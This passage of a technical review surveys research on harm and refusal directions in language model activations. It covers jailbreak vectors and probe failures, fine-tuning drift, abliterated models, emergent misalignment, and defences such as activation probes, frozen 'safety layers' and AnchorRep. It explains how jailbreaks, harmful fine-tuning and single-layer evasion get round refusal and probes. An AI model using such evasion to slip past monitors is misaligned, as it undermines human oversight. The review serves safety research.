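| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |
| MPT-7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In four of these models, much of the protective effect came from the part of the vector along the harm direction. Weakening the harm signal is therefore probably one way different jailbreaks work. In MPT-7B, removing that part made almost no difference, so jailbreaks there must rely mainly on something else. In the other four, the remaining vector still stopped more jailbreaks than a random vector did.

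In Vicuna 13B, the harm signal was already weaker at layer 20 of 40, so these jailbreaks cannot be changing it only in the last layers, as a late override would. In Qwen1.5-14B, subtracting the jailbreak vector worked well at middle layers and much less well at early or late ones. Ball and colleagues did not track the signal through every layer, so they could not show where it first weakened.

### Harm scores before the last token

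Most of these measurements come from the end of the prompt or the position immediately after it. If harmful intent can still be decoded at earlier tokens, a curve that shows it fading with depth may describe only that one position.

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last token of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts in three models. Doda then tested the probes on held-out harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates.

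| Model | Plain requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Safe XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 72% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 87% | 33% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95% | 64% | 36% |

A lower threshold would catch more disguised requests but also flag even more safe prompts. A larger probe didn't reliably help. The probes compressed each vector to 64 numbers before classifying it, and raising that number to 1,024 increased detection from 72% to 78% in Llama but reduced it from 64% to 56% in OLMo3.

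Doda also found that the probes captured only 2.4% to 3.5% of the squared length of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, compared with 9% to 13% for the ordinary harm direction. In these models' 4,096-dimensional space, a 64-dimensional probe would capture about 1.6% of a random direction's squared length. The probes therefore picked up almost none of what set the missed jailbreaks apart. But that difference includes the effect of the template text, so it isn't necessarily harm represented in a new form.

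Doda also applied the same probes to every token, not only the last. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks across the three models, Doda could locate the original request inside the template. In all 279, at least one token in the request scored above the threshold, although the last token scored low. In Llama, the peak score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

The probes' high scores on jailbreak prompts are weak evidence that harmful intent remains decodable, because harmless prompts produced high scores too. When Doda scored each prompt by its highest-scoring token, the probes flagged every jailbreak and every safe XSTest prompt. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt can give meaningless scores at other positions.

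Doda had more success with a method that uses the whole sequence of tokens. It compresses each token's vector to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each treats a prompt as a series of moves between two states, with typical activations for each state. A new prompt of $T$ tokens, with compressed vectors $z_1$ to $z_T$, gets the score

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\left[\log p_{\text{harm}}(z_{1:T}) - \log p_{\text{harmless}}(z_{1:T})\right]$$

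which is positive if the harmful model fits the sequence better. Without any training on jailbreaks, the method caught 90% to 95% of those that the last-token probes had missed. It also flagged fewer safe prompts, at 6% to 15%. Information that separates these jailbreaks from XSTest prompts is therefore available outside the last token.

The test doesn't show that this information is about harm. XSTest's safe prompts are short questions without a jailbreak template, and the template's unusual text might resemble the harmful training prompts more than the harmless ones. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show whether the method responds to the request or to the template.

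### Frozen probes at every layer

Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026) included that kind of control in *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*. They studied an attack in which earlier turns of a conversation show the model reasoning its way to harmful answers. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. With 16 such turns, the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers rose from 50% to 94%.

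Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe at each layer on the last tokens of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts without the attack. They tested the frozen probes on 100 new prompts of each kind, with the same harmful conversations placed before both kinds. Without the attack, the probes classified nearly all prompts correctly at almost every layer. With it, they still classified nearly all the harmless prompts correctly, but the share of harmful prompts they classified correctly fell to near zero at most layers. That share fell further with 16 earlier turns than with four.

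The probes failed at most depths, which rules out a signal that formed normally and faded only near the output. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack selectively moves harmful prompts to the harmless side of the boundary, but an equal shift in both groups could produce the same accuracies. Suppose harmless prompts score about −3 and harmful ones about 3, with the threshold at 0. If the earlier conversation lowers every score by 5, the groups move to about −8 and −2. The probe then labels every prompt harmless, although the groups are as far apart as before.

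Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that the groups do move closer together. In a two-dimensional plot of the last layer, harmful and harmless prompts shifted towards a common region under attack. But the plot leaves out most of the vector and covers only one layer. The AUROC of the frozen probes on the attacked prompts would be a better test at every depth, because shifting both groups' scores equally doesn't change it. If AUROC also fell to chance, a new probe trained on attacked prompts could show whether the harm signal had disappeared or only changed direction.

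## What fine-tuning does to the harm direction

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a jailbreak changes only the prompt. Developers use fine-tuning to turn base models, which only continue a text, into chat models, and many users then fine-tune the chat models again for their own tasks. A harm probe trained before fine-tuning may stop working afterwards, or the model may stop refusing harmful requests, and either can happen without the other.

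Fine-tuning can remove the information about harm from the activations, move it to a new direction, or leave it in the old direction but stop it from influencing refusal. Researchers can distinguish these outcomes by taking several measurements at the same layer before and after fine-tuning.

| What happens to harm information | New probe | Old probe | Angle between old and new directions | Refusals |
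|---|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears | Fails | Fails | Not meaningful | Likely to fall |
| It stays, but its direction turns | Works | Gets worse | Large | May or may not fall |
| It stays in place, but its link to refusal weakens | Works | Works | Small | Fall |

The angle between the harm directions before and after fine-tuning is meaningful because fine-tuning starts from the old model's weights, so the two models' vectors largely share the same coordinates. In two models trained separately from scratch, the same component can represent unrelated things. The outcomes can also occur together, as when a direction rotates and loses its influence on refusal.

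### From base model to chat model

Llorente-Saguer transferred the old probe, trained a new one, and measured the angle between the two. The table compares the base model's mean-difference direction, applied unchanged to the chat model, with a new direction fitted to the chat model at the same layer.

| Family (layer) | Angle | AUROC, old direction | AUROC, new direction | TPR at 1% FPR, old | TPR at 1% FPR, new |
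|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (22 of 24) | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.597 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (10 of 24) | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.815 | 0.821 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (6 of 16) | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.754 | 0.827 |
| Gemma-3-1B (19 of 26) | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 0.175 | 0.751 |

In the Qwen and Llama models, the old direction worked almost as well as a new one. The small differences in TPR mean little, because the test set had 750 harmless prompts and the threshold depended on the seven or eight that scored highest.

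In Gemma-3, the chat model's own direction worked well on the chat model, but the base model's direction did not, so fine-tuning had preserved the information but changed its direction. The chat model's direction also transferred poorly to the base model, where it detected 17.9% of harmful prompts, compared with 70.6% for the base model's own direction.

The 73° angle alone doesn't explain how the old probe failed. If activations varied equally in every direction, the probe would have kept only 29% of the separation between the classes, with an AUROC of about 0.72, but it kept about 70%. An AUROC of 0.922 would normally go with a TPR of about 0.37, twice the measured value, so a few harmless prompts must have scored unusually high along the old direction. Setting a new threshold wouldn't solve this, because Llorente-Saguer had already set one for the chat model.

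These are small models, but Llorente-Saguer repeated the comparison on Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and found angles of 16° to 18°. The old direction's AUROC was within 0.008 of the new one's, though in the 4-billion-parameter model the old direction's TPR was 0.094 lower. Llorente-Saguer did not repeat the comparison on larger Gemma models, so it isn't clear whether the 73° turn is typical of that family. The comparison also covers only one layer in each model, so it doesn't show how far the directions turned at other depths.

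### Models with refusal removed

Llorente-Saguer also tested the abliterated models, whose weights no longer produce the refusal direction. When each model used its own tuned direction, AUROC was up to 0.007 lower in the abliterated model than in the chat model. With mean-difference directions, it was up to 0.014 lower. Both of these maximum drops were in Qwen2.5, where the TPR of the tuned direction also fell from 0.834 to 0.718, though the confidence intervals for those two values overlap widely. The study reports that abliteration changed AUROC by at most 0.003, but that figure is how much worse the chat model's direction did on the abliterated model than the abliterated model's own direction.

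The harm directions of the chat and abliterated models were 11° to 42° apart, with the largest angle in Llama. Harm was still readable in the abliterated models along the chat model's direction. Of the three outcomes, this comes closest to a signal that stays in place while its link to refusal weakens, although Llorente-Saguer did not measure how often the abliterated models refused.

The result is also less surprising because abliteration removes a direction found at the last token of a templated prompt, while these probes pooled activations over all the tokens of a bare prompt. Subtracting the last-token direction had barely affected pooled detection in the chat models, so abliteration had little of the pooled signal to remove. Llorente-Saguer did not probe the last token in the abliterated models, so harm could be much harder to decode at that position, just before the reply begins.

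### Three ways to train refusal

The training method also affects the direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies.
- Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, in which the example replies first explain why a request is safe or harmful.
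- ORPO, a form of preference optimisation in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

They then computed a mean-difference direction between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer. Each of the three methods produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In every model, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one from reasoning-augmented training.

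The differences between the directions varied with depth. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, all three directions partly converged in layers 13 to 21. After that, the cosine between the supervised and ORPO directions fell slowly from 0.80 to 0.72. In Qwen3-8B, only the supervised and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers. The convergence was weakest in Llama.

Nguyen and colleagues also divided the length of the mean difference by the average length of the activations, to see where the difference was relatively large. With supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, this ratio peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen. With reasoning-augmented training, it rose gradually through both models without a sharp peak. Models trained this way often write out their reasoning before they answer, so the activations at the end of the prompt may contain less of the decision to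 refuse. This could explain the lack of a sharp peak.

Similar directions did not produce similar behaviour. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5% | 59.1% | 51.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.8% | 44.2% | 35.3% |
| Reasoning-augmented | 45.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
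| ORPO | 21.8% | 3.4% | 18.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced the most similar directions, but their rates of harmful answers were very different. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor predictor of how differently they will behave. ORPO's advantage may be partly due to its data, because it needs paired replies and Nguyen and colleagues had to train it on a different set of prompts.

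The study suggests that the harm direction rotates during post-training and that the post-training method influences its final orientation. It compares only the directions and their lengths, so it doesn't show whether a probe from the base model would fail in any of the post-trained models.

### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples can accidentally weaken its refusals. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction during fine-tuning. They trained chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday instructions for ten epochs (passes through the data). At several points, they recomputed the direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity with the original.

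The direction drifted throughout training, but the largest shift came in the first epoch. Du and colleagues attribute this to the model's large initial errors, which cause large changes to its weights. In the two Llama models, drift tended to increase with depth. In Qwen2 it was greatest in the middle layers, though the late layers also drifted strongly. A probe in an early layer might therefore lose less accuracy after fine-tuning than one near the output, at least in Llama. This pattern also suggests that Llorente-Saguer's comparison, which used layer 6 of 16 in Llama, could have missed larger changes in later layers.

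To test whether drift caused the loss of safety, Du and colleagues added a penalty to training:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\ell}\sum_{j} \left| r_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,j}^{\text{new}} - r_\ell \cdot h_{\ell,j}^{\text{old}} \right|$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the original direction at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\ell,j}$ is the vector of the $j$-th token in the training answer, before and after the weights change. The penalty grows when a vector moves along the original direction and is unaffected by movement at right angles to it. The number $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength.

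The next table gives the average attack success rate across six tests, two with plain harmful requests and four with jailbreaks. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
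| Strong penalty at the start only | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty at the start, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The penalty reduced drift, especially in the deeper layers, and preserved part of the models' safety with almost no loss of reasoning performance. It worked best at the start of training, when the direction would otherwise have moved fastest. Even so, the success rate in Llama 3 without safety examples was more than six times that of the original model.

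Some of the improvement in the last row comes from the safety examples rather than the penalty. In Llama 2, adding these examples to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 61.2% to 35.3%. Du and colleagues don't report that test for the other two models. In Llama 3, a different training method combined with the same examples gave a success rate of 11.0%, nearly as low as with their own method.

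The experiment shows that a penalty tied to this direction protects refusals, but it doesn't show that drift destroys them. The main comparisons don't include a penalty along a random direction. That comparison would show how much of the benefit comes simply from restricting change.

Drift could also result from weaker refusals. Du and colleagues compute what they call the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it can include both harm and refusal. Suppose the two groups of prompts originally differ by 2 along a harm direction and by 4 along a perpendicular refusal direction. If fine-tuning reduces the refusal difference to 1 and leaves the harm difference unchanged, the combined direction turns by 37°, but a harm probe that ignored refusal would work as well as before.

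These results best fit the explanation that the harm direction rotates during fine-tuning. They don't rule out a loss of information, because researchers can compute a mean-difference direction even when the two groups overlap almost completely, and the drift measurements don't include detection scores.

### Recognising harm after reasoning training

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for harm and refusal. They fine-tuned the chat models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning, none of them harmful. After fine-tuning, the 3B model fulfilled 20.3% of harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7B model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

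Zhu and colleagues trained two probes at every layer, one to separate 300 harmful prompts from 300 everyday instructions and the other to predict whether the model would refuse. After fine-tuning, the harm probe was still about 98% accurate in both models, but the refusal probe did no better at any layer than always predicting the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition.

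After fine-tuning, the refusal probe's accuracy fell to chance, but about 75% to 80% of replies to harmful requests were still not harmful enough to count as fulfilling them. The paper's introduction therefore overstates the change in behaviour when it describes refusals as falling from over 90% to chance.

Another possible explanation for that fall is that the fine-tuned model may decide whether to refuse while it reasons, so the activations for the prompt would not yet contain the decision. Every training example contained a long reasoning passage before the answer, and the model could have learned this format. Most of the harmful replies came from responses with extended reasoning, which fits this explanation. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure when one outcome is much more common than the other, and AUROC might have shown that the refusal probe retained some information.

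Differences in vocabulary and style could account for much of the harm probe's high score, because the harmful prompts came from the HEx-PHI benchmark and the harmless ones from Alpaca.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each layer changed, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares how a set of prompts is arranged in two models' activations and equals 1 when the arrangements match. They calculated it separately for harmful and harmless prompts and took the ratio of the changes:

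$$r_\ell = \frac{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmful})}{1 - \mathrm{CKA}_\ell(\text{harmless})}$$

At layer 20 of the 3B model, CKA was 0.920 for harmful prompts and 0.957 for harmless ones, so the arrangement of harmful prompts had changed nearly twice as much. The ratio of harmful to harmless change peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of 36. In the 28-layer 7B model, it was highest in layers 15 to 19, at 1.25 to 1.50, and below 1 from layer 21 on. Some early layers of the 3B model also had high ratios, but their activations had barely changed.

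Neither the new harm probe nor CKA can detect a simple rotation, because the new probe is fitted after the rotation and CKA stays at 1 if all the vectors rotate together. Zhu and colleagues would have needed to apply the original harm probe to the fine-tuned models to find out whether the harm direction stayed in place.

They measured movement along a fixed direction derived from refusing and compliant replies. In the 7B model, harmful prompts moved away from refusal at every layer from 15 to 19. In the 3B model, the movement changed sign from layer to layer and averaged almost zero. Across prompts, this movement correlated with the change in harmfulness at 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. The positive sign is puzzling because negative movement means movement away from refusal, so the correlation should be negative unless the harmfulness change was calculated in reverse.

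Penalising this movement during training returned harmful compliance to about its original level in both models. In the 7B model, a penalty on layers 15 to 19 was enough. In the 3B model, a penalty on layers 20 to 26 failed because the movement persisted in later layers, so Zhu and colleagues had to extend the penalty to layers 19 to 32. The 7B result is ambiguous because the penalty also made the model use extended reasoning less often, and most of the harmful replies had come from extended reasoning.

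This case suggests that the link between harm and refusal weakened, though the harm direction may also have rotated. Reasoning training does not always have this effect. Harmful compliance did not rise in Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. Training Qwen2.5-3B on a different mathematics dataset raised it only slightly, from 10.0% to 12.7%, and did not improve the model's reasoning.

### Probes shared by misaligned models

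Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) produced six such models from Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers. They trained one on insecure code and each of the others on poor advice about one subject: finance, medicine, extreme sports, law or security.

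In a preliminary analysis, researchers trained a probe at every eighth layer to tell a model's harmful answers from its harmless ones. A grader labelled each answer, so the probes detected the model's behaviour rather than the user's intent. A harmless question about gender roles, for example, can receive a harmful answer. The probes used activations averaged over the answer, whereas most harm probes use activations from the prompt.

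Within each model, the probes' AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.95, with the best results around layers 32 to 48. Weckauff and colleagues then tested each probe on the other five models. All 30 combinations scored above chance, and their scores also peaked around layers 32 to 48. The mean-difference directions for harmful answers were fairly similar in many pairs of models, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 among the finance, sports and medical models.

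Probes that detected whether a model was describing itself as misaligned transferred even better, although the angles between some models' directions were much larger. The cosine between the finance and insecure-code models' directions averaged only 0.13 across layers. These cosines compare mean-difference directions, while the transferred probes used logistic regression, so the two measurements don't concern exactly the same directions. Within each model, the directions for harmful answers and for self-description were nearly at right angles. This may help explain why three of the models gave many harmful answers but consistently chose a description of a well-behaved AI as the closer match to themselves.

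The results may overstate how well the probes transfer between models, because all six models answered the same 350 questions. If certain questions tend to provoke harmful answers, a probe could learn to recognise those questions in one model and score well on them in another. Testing each probe on new questions would remove this advantage.

The results favour a representation that stays decodable in a broadly shared direction, because the probes should have transferred poorly if each kind of fine-tuning had turned the direction differently. They don't show whether that direction was already present in Qwen2.5-32B, because the probes were never applied to the original model. Researchers could check by running the fine-tuned models' answers through the original model and testing the same probes on its activations.

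## Defences that act at chosen layers

Some defences read activations at chosen layers to detect harmful requests, and others protect or retrain the model at certain depths. Each works only if harm or refusal relates to layer depth in the way the defence assumes. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents harm in the model's activations or weaken its link to refusal, and either change can undermine these defences.

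| Defence | What must be true about depth | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Read one layer | The harm signal keeps its layer and direction | The probe misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones |
| Stop the model early | The signal appears before most of the computation | Stopping saves little, or the decision is less accurate |
| Read several layers | Probes at different layers make different mistakes | Extra probes catch few additional requests |
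| Freeze layers during fine-tuning | Refusal depends only on those layers | Changes in other layers remove refusal |
| Train representations at one layer | Harmful requests affect the reply through that layer's representation | Attacks avoid the change, or ordinary answers get worse |

### One probe and a million requests

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 0.1% of them harmful, and blocks every request that a single-layer probe flags. Llorente-Saguer's tuned directions caught 79.7% of harmful prompts on average at a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, the probe would catch 797 of the 1,000 harmful requests and block 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

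$$\frac{797}{797 + 9{,}990} \approx 7.4\%$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate. At that rate, a probe would raise fewer than one false alarm on average across the 750 harmless prompts in Llorente-Saguer's test set, so checking whether a probe is good enough for this service would take a far larger test.

False alarms do less harm if they lead to a second check instead of a block. The probe would send 10,787 requests, about 1.1% of the total, to a slower and more accurate classifier. The 203 harmful requests that it missed would still get through.

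The 1% rate also applies only to prompts like those used to set the threshold. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a threshold that blocked 1% of a general collection of instructions blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a benchmark. At the 26% rate, the service would block about 260,000 harmless requests.

### Stopping halfway through the prompt

If a probe at layer 16 of 32 flags a request, the model can stop there, before the upper layers process the prompt. If one layer processing one token counts as one unit of work, a 500-token prompt takes 16,000 units to process and a 500-token answer would take another 16,000 to generate. Stopping at layer 16 takes only 8,000 units, which avoids half the work of processing the prompt and three-quarters of the total.

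The saving applies only to flagged requests. If all requests were this long, stopping 1.1% of them at layer 16 would save about 0.8% of the service's computation. A probe at the last layer would still save about 0.5%, because it also stops the model before it generates an answer. The real savings would be smaller, since the model would have refused many of the harmful requests in a sentence or two.

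A bigger advantage of probes is that they reuse activations the model computes anyway, whereas a separate guard model must process every request itself. Even HERALD, which reads every layer, needs only 262 KB of stored directions for a 32-layer model. But HERALD can't stop the model early, and neither can the detector in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which reads only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. That detector reached an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak and 83% to 84% on two other benchmarks.

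Stopping too early can also reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' probes did poorly in the early layers but had nearly reached their best accuracy by the middle of the model, so stopping halfway would lose little accuracy. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, by contrast, Llorente-Saguer's best layer for pooled activations was 22 of 24, so stopping there would save almost no computation.

### Do probes at different layers fail separately?

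A second probe helps only if it catches requests that the first one misses. The table shows how two probes would perform on the same million requests if each had a detection rate of 79.7% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| The two probes' decisions | Rule for blocking | Harmful requests caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Either probe flags it | 959 | 19,880 |
| Independent | Both probes flag it | 635 | 100 |
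| Always the same | Either rule | 797 | 9,990 |

Real probes are unlikely to be independent, because they read the same residual stream and are often trained on the same prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the probes at layers 8 and 16 both missed every prompt that an attacker had adapted to the defences, so combining them would not have helped. But the layer 8 probe blocked only 21 of 100 plain harmful prompts, so this pair is a weak test of combining two good probes. Liu and colleagues' detector, which combines several layers, was harder to evade than one that uses a single layer, though some attacks still succeeded.

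*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes combining a defence that acts on the prompt with a probe that reads the activations for the first few words of the reply. The probe stops the model if those activations indicate a harmful answer. It is meant for attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer, which can make the activations at the end of the prompt look harmless.

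The paper originally reported that reply probes at the lowest layers often failed on unfamiliar openings, and that the two-stage system blocked nearly all attacks. In November 2026, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's experimental results unsupported, so it is unknown whether the two-stage system works or whether deeper reply probes generalise better. The lowest layers could plausibly do badly, since their activations represent little beyond the words themselves.

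Mitra's note exempts a theoretical argument. Suppose a defence intervenes only when

$$\mathrm{align}(h, R) < \tau$$

where $h$ is the activation at one layer, $R$ is a reference for harmless activations and $\tau$ is a threshold. An attack that keeps the alignment above $\tau$ will not trigger the defence, however often the defence checks.

This follows from the rule, but it doesn't show that an attack can meet the condition and still produce a harmful answer. Mitra's evidence for that came from the unsupported experiments. The same argument applies to the proposed remedy, because the reply probe also reads a single layer and will miss any attack whose activations fall on the harmless side of its boundary.

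### Freezing the "safety layers"

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, proposed protecting a model's refusals during fine-tuning by leaving certain layers unchanged. To find these layers, the researchers compared the last-token vectors within pairs of prompts, some with two normal prompts and others with one normal and one malicious prompt. In the lowest layers, the average cosine similarity was nearly the same for both kinds of pair. In higher layers, the vectors in mixed pairs became less similar than those in normal pairs.

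For example, suppose the average cosine at layer 12 is 0.8 for normal pairs and 0.6 for mixed pairs. The corresponding angles are 37° and 53°, a gap of 16°. The layers where this gap opens and widens are the candidates. The researchers then multiplied the weights of candidate layers by a constant and counted how many harmless but alarming questions the model refused. They adjusted the ends of the range to find the layers with the greatest effect on refusals. In Llama-3-8B, these were layers 6 to 12 of 32.

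Fine-tuning normally calculates a gradient for each weight to determine how that weight should change. The proposed method sets the gradients in the safety layers to zero, so only the other layers change. The researchers reported that this preserved much more of the models' safety than full fine-tuning, while performing similarly on the new task and using less computation.

Their tests used ordinary instructions and data containing a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests the same layer ranges against 100 openly harmful examples and compares the results with those from freezing an equal number of layers elsewhere in each model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models refused, with ranges across three training runs.

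| Model | Published safety layers | Before fine-tuning | After, safety layers frozen | After, other layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 of 32 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 of 18 | 93–97% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the published layers was no better than freezing other layers. This shows that the protection fails against someone who deliberately trains a model on harmful examples. It doesn't contradict the original results, which concerned milder data.

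To locate the damage in six models, the same researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's vectors at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B (layers 0 to 31), doing this at low layers had little effect, but doing it at layer 15 restored refusal. They then froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the fine-tuning. Refusal still fell from at least 92% to 1% or less, but restoring it now required original vectors from layer 27 or 28, because the harmful training had changed the upper layers instead.

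This result shows why the layers where refusal breaks aren't necessarily the layers to defend. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so a trainable layer near the output can counteract what the frozen layers added. The last layers were less able to do this in two OLMo-2 models, which still refused 33% to 96% of harmful requests when only the last one or two layers were trainable.

Freezing the lower layers still had some benefits. Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, rated 89% to 95% of the replies from the fine-tuned OLMo-2-13B as unsafe, but only 23% to 63% with freezing. Many replies gave a legal or ethical warning instead of a standard refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing also preserved most refusals when 5% of a 100-example training set was harmful, and the model still learned its task. When 15% was harmful, the refusal rate fell to between 8% and 14%. Freezing may therefore help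 a company whose customers' data contains a few harmful examples by accident.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that earlier work had already found that freezing safety-related weights was not enough. Studies agree more about where safety-related layers are. *Panacea* (2025) compares several studies of Llama-2-7B and concludes that most point to the early and middle layers. Those layers make up much of the model, however, and the more precise ranges differ. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, also identify "safety layers", which they place among the early layers.

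The term also covers layers with opposite effects. *SLDR* (2026), a method for repairing models after harmful fine-tuning, distinguishes layers that increase refusal when strengthened from those that reduce it, and uses both kinds to choose where to make repairs.

Identifying a model's safety-relevant layers may be more useful for checking training data than for choosing which layers to freeze. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses activations from one layer to rank training examples by how likely they are to weaken refusal. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples from Alpaca, the ranking from layer 13 produced the most vulnerable model, so it was the best at finding examples to remove. They tested only layers 11 and above, which excludes most of the range from 6 to 12, so they could have missed a better layer there.

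### Training the middle layer in AnchorRep

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, changed the representation at one layer to protect models from attacks developed on other models. Their method trains a small set of added weights so that the defended model arranges harmful prompts differently from a second, unchanged model called the anchor. It measures the similarity of the two arrangements with CKA, at a layer halfway through the defended model. The training loss is

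$$L = \gamma L_{\text{CKA}} + \alpha L_{\text{refusal}} + \beta L_{\text{coherency}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{KL}} + \delta L_{\text{LM}}$$

The CKA term pushes the representations of harmful prompts away from the anchor's arrangement, and the refusal term moves them towards a refusal direction. The coherency term limits changes to activations, particularly for harmless prompts, and the KL term keeps the model's word predictions on those prompts close to the original. The optional LM term trains weakly protected models to write refusals. The Greek letters are the terms' weights.

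Wertheizer and colleagues report three main measures:

- Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that lead to an unsafe answer.
- Benign garble rate is the share of answers to harmless prompts that are gibberish. A broken model can look safe without this measure, because gibberish contains no harmful instructions.
- Change in over-refusal is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

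In Mistral-7B, the method reduced the success rate of attacks from 36% to about 1%. It caused no garbled answers but increased over-refusal by 4 points. Attacks on the other four models succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time even without the method, so those models provide much less evidence that it works.

The researchers applied the loss at different layers to find the best depth. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. They ran the comparison once with early training settings and again with the final ones.

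| Layer (depth) | Garbled answers, early settings | Garbled answers, final settings | Change in over-refusal, final settings | Highest attack success, final settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (25%) | 12.2% | 0% | +52.0 | 2% |
| 12 (38%) | 13.3% | 0.1% | −1.6 | 0% |
| 14 (44%) | 53.3% | 0% | +10.3 | 8% |
| 15 (47%) | 96.7% | 0% | +51.1 | 3% |
| 16 (50%) | 0–1% | 0% | +4.4 | 2% |
| 17 (53%) | 3.3% | 0% | +16.2 | 3% |
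| 18 (56%) | 3.3% | 0% | +50.1 | 1% |
| 20 (63%) | 4.4% | 0.1% | −1.6 | 3% |

With the early settings, the defence garbled Mistral's output and made the model almost unusable when applied at layers 14 and 15, which Wertheizer and colleagues call a critical zone. They suggest that it disrupted safety representations while the model was forming them. But the garbling disappeared at the same layers with the final settings, which pulled the model less strongly towards refusal and did more to preserve its original predictions. The zone therefore depends on the training settings as well as on Mistral. Choosing the wrong layer could still do harm, since training at layer 15 raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 51 percentage points.

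The table also contradicts the claim that only the halfway layer works. Applying the defence at layer 12 stopped every attack without increasing over-refusal. However, the paper lists identical results for layers 12 and 20 on all four measures of usefulness, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

In Llama-3-8B, training at layer 15 instead of 16 raised attack success from 0–2% to 13–22%. The undefended model's rate was below 3%, so training at layer 15 was much worse than no defence. Layer 14 did nearly as well as layer 16, with rates of 0–3%. Since attack success was low for the layers on both sides of 15, part of the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs.

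Each layer had only one run, and results can vary widely between runs. Two runs at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B lowered over-refusal by 27.5 and 7.7 points. The researchers also tuned the loss weights for the halfway layer and reused them at every other layer, which gave the halfway layer an advantage.

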